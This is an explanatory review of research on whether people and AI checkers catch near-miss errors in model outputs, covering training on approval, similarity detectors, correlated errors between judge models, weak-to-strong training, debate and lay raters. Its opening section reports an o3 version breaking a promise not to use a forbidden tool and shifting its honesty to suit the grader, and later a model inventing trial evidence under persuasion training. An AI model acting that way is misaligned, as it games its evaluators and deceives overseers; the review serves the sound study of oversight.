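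The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
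| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. They also found a general shift towards the grader's preferences in coding style. They studied only one training run, and had to adjust their method repeatedly before it gave reliable results.

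This experiment doesn't directly measure how often people miss errors, because nobody in it checked answers for errors and the grader in the documents was an automated program. It is still relevant because a model that takes its grader's preferences into account might exploit a blind spot deliberately, instead of finding it by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the grader is flawed, such a model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

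Training can also remove signs that help people spot errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, the models gave thousands of wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%. One way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after. Training on human approval is only part of post-training, so it may not be the cause. But people who rely on contradictions to spot a model's errors, as some of Recchia and colleagues' participants did, would have fewer to find.

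### Whether training favours near-misses

These studies support the claim that training on approval can favour errors the evaluator misses, but they give little support to the narrower claim that it favours near-miss errors.

There is a theoretical case for the narrower claim. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With such a penalty, the best-scoring model gives each answer $y$ with probability

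$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table takes the reward to be the chance of approval, sets $\beta$ to 0.5, and uses the invented detection rates from the earlier example of errors that survive a check.

| Answer | Chance of approval | Share before training | Share after training |
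|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 50% | 79.8% |
| Near-miss error | 70% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Distant error | 5% | 40% | 10.5% |

With training, near-misses grow from a fifth of all errors to almost half, but they do not become more common overall. Their share grows because training mostly replaces distant errors with correct answers, which win approval even more often than near-misses do. When the model has no correct answer available, as with most of the shortened QuALITY passages, near-misses do become more common.

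This calculation assumes that an answer's closeness to the truth determines whether it wins approval. A real model can also change how it presents an answer, and the experiments mostly show models doing that. In the QuALITY experiment, each question had only one wrong option. Wen and colleagues measured miss rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it had chosen the same wrong option both times and only its argument for that option had changed.

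In programming, a more convincing answer could be further from correct. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest evidence against a shift towards near-misses. The researchers trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, rewarding them for persuading another model to convict. When the receiving model began with a 10% belief in conviction, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. But the later inventions were easier to identify. When the researchers gave claims from different stages of training to the same version of the model, it mistook fewer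 of the later ones for real evidence. The reward had led to more blatant errors, although a model did the checking and people might find different claims hard to spot.

Training on human approval could reinforce near-misses if the reward model can't distinguish them from correct answers. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, includes an answer that wrongly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement rather than superposition. If a reward model scores this answer and the correct one equally, training won't favor the correct one. To find out whether this makes near-misses more common, researchers would have to train a model on approval and compare how far its wrong answers are from the truth before and after.

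## Models as the weaker checker

Language models now do much of the checking that people find slow or expensive, such as grading test answers, filtering training text, scoring outputs during training and monitoring deployed systems. A model has usually been trained on more medical or legal text than a lay verifier has read, so it should be better at making the distinctions needed to catch near-miss errors. But it may still accept a wrong answer because the answer resembles the right one. In the experiment described earlier, a model abandoned 99% of unrelated wrong answers but only 75% of plausible ones.

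### Medical answers written to fool models

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 10,000 questions about biomedical research. For each question, a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, received the correct answer and the supporting passage, and had to write a wrong answer that was similar in meaning. Three other models then compared the two answers without the passage and picked the one that seemed more accurate. The researchers normally kept a wrong answer only if it fooled at least one of the three, and labelled it "hard" if it fooled all of them.

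They then asked a range of models to detect the false answers and scored them by F1, which combines the share of false answers a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o, the best model without the passage, scored 0.84 on the easy answers and 0.63 on the hard ones. With the passage, it scored 0.95 and 0.81.

Some of this drop follows from the definition, because an answer counts as hard when it fools models, and the three models that sorted the answers were also tested. But GPT-4o was not one of the three, so its lower score suggests that an answer that fools several models is likely to fool another.

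A separate analysis examined how close wrong answers were to the correct one. The researchers generated 50 wrong answers per question and grouped them by meaning, so that answers in a group implied each other. Answers in the same group tended to have the same success or failure at fooling the models, which suggests that content mattered more than wording. The groups that fooled models were closer to the correct answer, with an average similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696 for the others.

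That difference is statistically reliable but very small. Qwen generated all of these answers to be similar to the truth, so the comparison covers a narrow range and doesn't test how models would treat answers far from the truth.

The results by error type give less support to the idea that near-misses are the hardest to detect. About three-quarters of the wrong answers misinterpret the question. For example, when asked whether high doses of vitamin C help patients with sepsis survive, one answer says that vitamin C is water-soluble. Answers that give the wrong biological mechanism, such as aspirin reducing inflammation by blocking calcium channels, are closer to near-misses. A small Qwen model detected 68% of the wrong mechanisms and 69% of the misinterpretations. It did best on fabricated evidence (77%) and worst on incomplete answers (54%), which fits the earlier argument that checkers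 struggle to notice what is missing.

Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". GPT-4o then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, and its F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80. In the experiments on film details, people with AI advice almost never declined to answer, so a model may be the more cautious checker in this respect. That caution only helps if someone else can judge the other 66%.

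### Detectors that compare texts

Running a large model on every answer costs money, so some developers use cheaper detectors. A common type turns the answer and a source document into embeddings and flags the answer if the two are too far apart. Such a detector measures only closeness, so it should perform worst on near-miss errors.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that combined three measures of this kind. For each set of answers, Sinha adjusted the detector to flag about 95% of the wrong ones, then measured the share of correct ones it also flagged, which the paper calls the false positive rate.

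| Source of the wrong answers | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| Answers and summaries by several models | 88% |
| Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The similarity detector worked perfectly on swapped answers, the most distant errors in the table. To catch 95% of ChatGPT's errors, however, it had to flag every correct answer too. Newer OpenAI embedding models did no better. GPT-4o-mini, which read and judged the ChatGPT answers, flagged only 7% of the correct ones but missed a third of the errors, so reading the answers greatly reduces the problem without solving it. When Sinha relaxed the similarity detector until it also missed a third of the errors, it still flagged about 78% of the correct answers.

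*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) traces the failure to the fact that embeddings reflect shared vocabulary and topic but not truth. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both city names that fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?", so their embeddings are about equally close to the question's embedding.

Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, similarity to the question scored 0.365 and a model trained to judge whether one text implies another scored 0.311, so both methods tended to prefer the misconception. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to writing style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious.

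Sinha and Marín report conflicting results for the ChatGPT answers, which come from a collection called HaluEval. Sinha's detector could not separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas Marín separated them with a score of 0.941 using similarity alone. One likely reason is that Sinha compared each answer with the source document and Marín compared it with the question. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers because researchers asked it for false ones, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. Marín suspects that text written this way carries traces of the instruction, which a detector can pick up.

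To avoid those traces, Marín had a person without expertise answer 212 questions from memory. Similarity to the question identified the right answer in 69–78% of these pairs, compared with 88–97% for HaluEval (guessing would give 50%). The rate was only 57% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, but 88% in subjects where mistakes brought in vocabulary from elsewhere, such as describing the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding. One person wrote all the wrong answers, so the exact rates may not generalise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the detector responds only to changes of vocabulary.

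### Errors that two models share

A second model is useful as a checker only if it gets different things wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite two 2025 papers that found models' errors overlap substantially, and more so for more capable models: *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues. In the second paper, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of the questions in one collection of tests and 17.7% in another.

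Developers often try to reduce this overlap by choosing a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea with 15 open models from five families, which judged the same true and false claims. They were interested in how often two models both accept a false claim, since nobody gets a warning in that case. If the models' miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, that share is

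$$P(\text{both accept})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same claims.

The researchers took some verdicts from the models' one-word answers and others from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal calculations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

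The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose both models have a miss rate of 20%. They both accept 9.8% of false claims if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both miss rates fall to 10%, the share drops to 4.2%. Choosing a more accurate checker therefore helps more than choosing one from a different family, unless the difference in accuracy is small. The overlap for individual pairs in the experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so developers would do better to measure it for the pair they plan to use.

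Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They tested each model on a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models label both claims true, both must be wrong about one of them. This check can't catch two models that label the false claim true and the true one false, because their answers are consistent. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models labeled true were false, and the check caught only a minority of these errors.

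A near-miss error that two models share would probably escape this check. If both mistake sensitivity for predictive value, they will accept the 90% answer and reject the 9% one without contradicting themselves. The experiment doesn't show how common such cases are, because Gorbett and colleagues did not classify the false claims by how far they were from the truth. The models also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and they judged fixed claims rather than each other's work.

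Adding judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much independent information as two.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Shared and repeated errors matter even more when one model's verdicts are used to train another. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and hope that the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this setup as an analogy for people supervising systems that know more than they do. It can work because the strong model may already have the relevant knowledge and mainly need the labels to show it what the task is.

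A common measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when researchers train it on correct labels.

Two teachers with the same accuracy can give very different results. Suppose each teacher labels 10,000 answers as right or wrong and gets 2,000 of them wrong, and a student trained on correct labels would reach 100% accuracy. The first teacher makes its mistakes at random, so about 80% of its labels are correct for every kind of question. A student that learns the most common label for each kind will therefore be right nearly every time, which closes almost the whole gap between the teacher's 80% and the 100% ceiling.

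The second teacher errs only on 2,000 answers that confuse sensitivity with predictive value, all of which it labels as correct. A student that learns the usual label for each kind of question now learns the confusion too. Its accuracy stays at 80% and it recovers none of the gap. As with annotators who share a misconception, more labels from the same teacher would not help.

Near-miss errors seem especially likely to be consistent, because a teacher that lacks a distinction will tend to make the same substitution whenever the distinction matters. A strong student might resist copying these errors if it learned the distinction earlier and can infer from the other labels that its task is to identify correct answers. This is less likely if the student has the same misconception. According to Gorbett and colleagues, Goel's team found that weak-to-strong training works less well when the two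 models' outputs are more alike.

### Experts and models on the same flaws

So far the comparison has been between models. *FindTheFlaws*, the collection of flawed solutions introduced earlier, also shows how models compare with experts. It has five datasets:

- Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems from mathematics, science and finance, with errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers reviewed.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 graduate-level science questions, with flawed solutions that experts made subtler.
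- Adversarial MedQA has medical exam questions with GPT-4's own answers, most of them wrong.
- CELS has 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, which experts checked sentence by sentence.
- Python650 has 648 programming problems, half of them with a bug in the solution.

Recchia and colleagues tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones. They also had experts who had not set the reference answers do the same task for some of the material.

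| Material | Expert accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 57.7% | 84.2% (o3-mini) |
| Sentences about surgery | 91.1% | 91.2% (o3-mini) |
| Sentences about law | 89.5% | 89.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Sentences about Lojban | 92.3% | 83.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Python programs | 98.4% | 97.2% (o3-mini) |

The models outperformed the clinicians most clearly on medical exam answers, where the clinicians accepted 56% of the flawed answers and o3-mini accepted 22%. But the clinicians who helped build this dataset often disagreed with one another and with the answer key. The key follows US practice and most of these clinicians worked in the UK, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

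The expert did better than the models on Lojban, which has much less text to learn from, because the expert rejected only 1% of the correct sentences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 30%. Claude accepted fewer of the flawed sentences, about 8% compared with about 13% for the expert, although the expert judged a smaller sample. The expert also correctly explained the error in 87% of the flawed sentences, compared with 72% for the best model.

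The models were similarly prone to reject solutions on GPQA Diamond Plus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 8% of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 42% of the sound ones. Its low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that it could detect the flaws. It identified the first error in 65% of the flawed solutions, which is probably a better measure of that ability.

Both people and models did badly when an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In one part of Python650, the explanations are right about whether a program works but wrong about why. Individual programmers identified the same problem as the reference in 26% of cases, and the best model did so in 24%. The programmers often disagreed about what the problem was, so these figures may understate how much they noticed. But a correct conclusion may also make a checker less likely to look for faults in the reasoning.

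### From critic models to AI reviewers

Developers can also train a model to find faults. According to Recchia and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of summaries in 2022, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to programming. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and used the results to train critics.

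Whoever plants a bug understands the code well enough to know that it is wrong. A natural bug may have gone unnoticed, perhaps because it depends on a distinction that neither the model nor its reviewers drew. A critic that finds most planted bugs may therefore find a smaller share of natural ones. Marín's results suggest a similar gap for false statements, since the detectors did much better on errors that ChatGPT had written on request than on those a person had made from memory.

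By 2026, developers were offering models as reviewers of whole scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. They put at most four errors in any copy of a paper, and the systems also reviewed a clean copy. Three models judged whether each review had found the planted errors. A human also checked one paper and agreed with 96% of the models' verdicts on it.

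The table shows the average share of errors found, leaving out two small systems that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
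| | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The systems missed subtle errors 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as blatant ones, depending on the type of error and the field. The ratio was higher in the Moses experiments, where people missed close errors 1.8 to 2.5 times as often as more remote ones, but the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The increase in misses as errors became subtler was statistically reliable for citations in both fields, but for numbers and mathematics only in machine learning.

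The three grades that Zubeldia and colleagues call "severity" describe how large and conspicuous an error is. Nobody rated the consequences of relying on it. A slightly misquoted value counts as subtle, and a reversed conclusion counts as blatant. Here the more conspicuous error would probably also do more harm, but in other cases the opposite could easily be true. One blatant error changes 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract, but the correct number is immediately clear from the rest of the paper. One subtle error starts a sum at zero instead of one, which breaks the formula because the first term divides by zero. For general errors, the grades don't reliably reflect conspicuousness either, because the subtle ones include typos, which are easier to spot than a mismatch between the methods and the results.

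Citation errors were the hardest to find and most closely resemble the lay verifier's problem. To catch one, a reviewer has to know what another paper says, which the text under review doesn't show. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, always fetches the cited papers it checks. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models' recall of the literature seems better, GPT-5.5 found 58% from memory and Skepthical found 53%.

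In this test, Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs and open files, could download the cited papers but never did. Longer instructions led it to write scripts to check numbers and equations, and raised its overall detection rate in astrophysics from 29% to 61%.

Differences in method may also reduce shared errors more than differences in model family do. Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and Claude Code found 91%, and the errors they found were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). By the formula for shared errors, together they would miss only about 2%. The correlation was similarly low for citations, but together they would miss about 40% of those errors because each misses so many on its own.

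### Model judges in debates

Researchers often use a weaker model as the judge when they test debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) was the most varied early test, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and questions about images. Recchia and colleagues report that judges generally did better after debates than after consultancies, especially when the debaters could choose which answer to defend.

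Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge that believed everything it said would be over 90% accurate without catching a single error. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

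$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that it gives the wrong answer after a model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score, called the agent score difference, is about 0.29. A judge that believes every argument scores zero, because lying works as well as telling the truth.

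They tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a related scoring formula. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone, and the researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But in Carro and colleagues' later experiment, debates about little-known technology helped weaker AI judges much less consistently than they helped people.

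The subject matter may explain some of this difference. Even a weak judge can redo the arithmetic when a debater points to a wrong step in a school mathematics problem, but may have no comparable way to check which of two similar statutes applies when debaters disagree.

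## Lay and expert raters compared on the same outputs

If people overlook near-miss errors because they lack expertise, experts who read the same text should flag more of them. Translation researchers have compared experts and non-experts for years to find out whether the cheaper raters are good enough. But a finding that experts catch more errors overall is weaker evidence about near-misses than it seems.

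Researchers rarely sort errors by how close they are to the truth, and without doing so they can't tell whether laypeople catch fewer near-miss errors than distant ones. Suppose a text contains 50 errors of each kind, and experts catch 90 of the 100 while laypeople catch 60. The laypeople may have caught 30 of each kind, in which case closeness to the truth made no difference to them. Or they may have caught all 50 distant errors and only 10 near-misses.

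### Crowd workers and professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs competitions in which programs translate the same news articles and people rate the results. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had new raters judge translations from the 2020 competition in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They chose ten translations of each English text into German and ten of each Chinese text into English. Human translators had written three of the German versions and two of the English ones.

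Crowd workers and professional translators scored each segment, usually a sentence or so, on the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). A separate group of professionals marked individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying translation errors. They highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each a severity and a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or terminology. A major error may confuse or mislead readers because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error but wouldn't be misled by it.

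| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse, or unrelated to the original | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A segment with one major mistranslation and two minor grammar mistakes gets 7 penalty points. The final score is the average over three raters, and lower is better.

These severities don't measure how close an error is to being correct. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is about the smallest possible change to the sentence, but it counts as major because it changes the meaning. A mistranslation gets the same category whether the wrong word is closely related to the right one or unrelated to it.

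The penalties do not measure harm either. Freitag and colleagues gave major errors five points because that weight produced stable rankings that still distinguished the systems. They also dropped the higher "critical" level, which other users of the framework reserve for errors that are especially harmful in a particular application.

The 0–6 scale gives the most direct comparison between the two groups because both used it to score the same translations. These are the averages of the published scores for the human and machine versions.

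| Translation | Raters | Human versions | Machine versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Crowd workers | 5.18 | 5.00 | 0.18 |
| English to German | Professionals | 4.79 | 3.68 | 1.11 |
| Chinese to English | Crowd workers | 5.06 | 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Chinese to English | Professionals | 4.32 | 3.98 | 0.34 |

The professionals saw a gap between human and machine translation more than six times as large as the one crowd workers saw. Crowd workers scored the human translations into German 0.39 points higher than the professionals did, and the machine translations 1.32 points higher. Freitag and colleagues' conclusion that crowd workers underestimate human translations is therefore true only relative to machine translations.

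The crowd workers ranked the ten German versions in nearly the same order as the professionals did (rank correlation of about 0.94), but for Chinese the correlation was only about 0.34. The professionals ranked both human translators of the Chinese above every program, while the crowd workers ranked a program called THUNLP first and one of the humans seventh. The crowd's scores for all ten Chinese versions were within 0.28 points of one another, though, so small differences could easily change their order.

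The German result shows that raters can be good at telling which of two programs is better and still fail to notice how many mistakes both make. Ranking the programs correctly may be enough to choose one, but someone deciding whether to rely on a translation needs to notice its mistakes.

### What the crowd workers may have missed

Crowd workers gave only an overall score, so nobody can calculate their miss rate or list the errors they overlooked, but the professionals' error codes provide some indirect evidence. Mistranslated words and phrases account for about 63% of the extra penalty points that programs received compared with human translators in German, and about 85% in Chinese. Garbled or unrelated segments account for only about 5% and 1%. Most of the difference that crowd workers barely registered therefore came from wrong words in otherwise readable sentences.

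Near-misses would appear in this category, but so would many words that are far from the right one. Freitag and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Castilho and colleagues, who found in 2017 that crowd workers tend to be more accepting of translation errors, including subtle ones, than professional translators are.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives the choice of raters as one reason to doubt an earlier claim that a program translated Chinese into English as well as human translators did. The studies that supported using crowd workers had tested older, worse programs. Raters who can reliably spot a bad translation may not be adequate once programs stop making obvious mistakes. According to Freitag and colleagues, later comparisons found that professionals could distinguish human from machine translations when crowd workers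 couldn't.

But the groups differed in more than expertise. Six professionals did all the rating on the 0–6 scale for each language pair, and each got a lot of practice by rating thousands of segments. There were 276 crowd workers for German and 70 for Chinese. Some may have clicked on a high score without reading closely, which would also shrink the gap between good and bad translations. Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per segment but only one from the crowd, which makes the crowd's scores noisier but wouldn't by itself shrink the average gap.

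Lay raters can also underrate correct output, as one of the German versions shows. Linguists had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked this version third, above every program, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth, below two programs. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Raters who judge output by its resemblance to the answer they expect will tend to mark down correct paraphrases and accept near-miss errors.

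### Hospital instructions explained back in English

A study of Google Translate seems to contradict these results. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used the tool to translate 20 common emergency department discharge instructions into seven languages. They recruited 20 bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care or as an interpreter or linguist. Each volunteer read the 20 translations in their native language and explained them in English to a member of the research team.

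The translations kept the meaning in 82.5% of the 400 cases. Taira and colleagues compared the figures for two languages with those from professional translators in a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues. That study also included ratings of potential harm.

| Language | Inaccurate according to volunteers | Inaccurate according to professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6% | 8% |
| Chinese | 18% | 19% |

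Taira and colleagues call the results almost identical and consider this important because researchers had long wondered whether patients and professionals see machine translations differently. But the two groups did not judge the same translations, because the studies used different instructions and Google changes its program over time. If the volunteers had easier sentences and were worse at noticing errors, for instance, the rates could still have been the same.

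The samples are also small. Three people judged the Chinese translations, and the 95% interval for their inaccuracy rate runs from about 10% to 30%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 60 judgements as independent when all three people read the same 20 instructions. Two groups can also reject similar shares of sentences without rejecting the same ones. If one group rejects 18 out of 100 sentences and another rejects 19, the two sets might not overlap at all, and the groups would then disagree about 37 sentences.

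The most important difference is that the volunteers didn't need to recognise an error to reveal it. If a volunteer read the wrong meaning and explained it faithfully, a researcher who knew the original could see that the meaning had changed. In one Armenian translation, permission to take ibuprofen became permission to take an "anti-tank missile". A Chinese one replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybean. Explaining these translations back would expose the errors, and should also expose a near-miss, such as a similar drug or the wrong number of days.

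The study by Taira and colleagues provides little evidence about whether laypeople notice errors, but it does suggest a way to use lay readers who can't judge accuracy themselves. The method needs someone who knows the intended meaning. That person is available when a doctor writes the instructions, but not when a patient asks a chatbot a question and nobody has written a correct answer. The researchers scored how serious each error was, but not how close it was to the intended meaning.

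### Raters who reward style

Work on early chatbots raised a different concern, that raters respond to how an answer sounds. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models imitated ChatGPT's style and had hardly improved in factual accuracy.

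In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted flaws in answers and found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive the answers were. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in the same outputs, and were particularly likely to miss errors in assertive answers.

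The models in these studies are now very old, and current ones make fewer errors of every kind. The findings are still relevant because they concern the raters. Wu and Aji varied the number and seriousness of the factual errors, but none of the three studies sorted errors by how close they were to the right answer. An assertive tone could hide errors that are far from the right answer as well as near-misses.

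*Chatty chatbots can mislead users*, a more recent account from Penn State University, suggests that tone can indeed make distant errors more believable.

McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each asked a chatbot one health question and got false information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it was blatantly wrong, as with the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

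Evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's friendliness makes people more likely to accept its errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers when it was polite. Both results could be right, since warmth and politeness differ, but together they make it hard to claim that a pleasant manner always hides errors.

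### False answers in two degrees

Of these studies, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) comes closest to testing how an error's closeness to the truth affects ratings. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a true answer, a slightly false one and a very false one to each question. In one example, the true answer describes something as white, the slightly false answer calls it pale violet, and the very false answer calls it brilliant neon green. The 419 participants, who had no special training, rated the true answers as most accurate, followed by the slightly false and then the very false ones.

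This agrees with the Moses experiments, but the researchers changed more than how false the answers were. The very false answer in the example also mentions a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". A reader with no view about the colour might reject it because it sounds like a conspiracy theory. The comparison also included no experts, so it can't show whether expertise helps more with slightly false answers than with very false ones.

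### Medical and legal advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses and view them to be as valid as doctors, despite low accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 lay people to rate AI-written answers to medical questions. Physicians had classified the answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants rated even the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

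This is a clearer failure than preferring one writing style over another, because the physicians had identified the answers as poor. But a single accuracy label covers answers that name a related disease, leave out a warning or are wrong from beginning to end, so the result doesn't show which kind of mistake participants overlooked.

The legal evidence is less direct. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 laypeople. When participants didn't know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. In the third experiment, participants told the two apart more often than chance would predict.

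Preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if that advice is worse. The experiments measured people's willingness to act on the advice and their ability to recognise its author, so they don't show how often people miss legal errors of any kind. They do show that people may choose a model's advice without being told it comes from a model, which deference to AI can't easily explain.

### When people decide to check

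Raters in experiments have to judge the outputs they are shown, but users can choose not to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked an open-ended question about whether respondents checked its results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did.

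These figures are probably higher than the real rates of checking. People tend to describe themselves as careful, especially after answering questions about AI mistakes, and those who skipped the question may check less than those who answered. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the participants checked the chatbot's answer when they had the option. That isn't directly comparable with checking "at least sometimes", but it shows that many people leave an answer unchecked even with a button for checking it in front of them.

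About a quarter of the 890 respondents said they compared results with other sources, such as search engines and websites. Those who didn't check often said that the task was unimportant, that checking would undo the time saved, or that they trusted the AI. Some had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable.

For near-misses, the most worrying group is the 11% who said they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are hard to detect. Let $s$ be the chance that an error arouses suspicion and $v$ the chance that a check then exposes it. If people accept everything they don't check, then

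$$\text{miss rate}=1-s\,v$$

Suppose a rater checks only answers that seem suspicious, and a check exposes 80% of errors of either kind. If distant errors arouse suspicion 90% of the time and near-misses only 10%, the rater misses 28% of distant errors and 92% of near-misses. A rater who checks every answer would miss 20% of both. In this invented example, the difference in miss rates between the two kinds of error comes entirely from which answers the rater decides to check.

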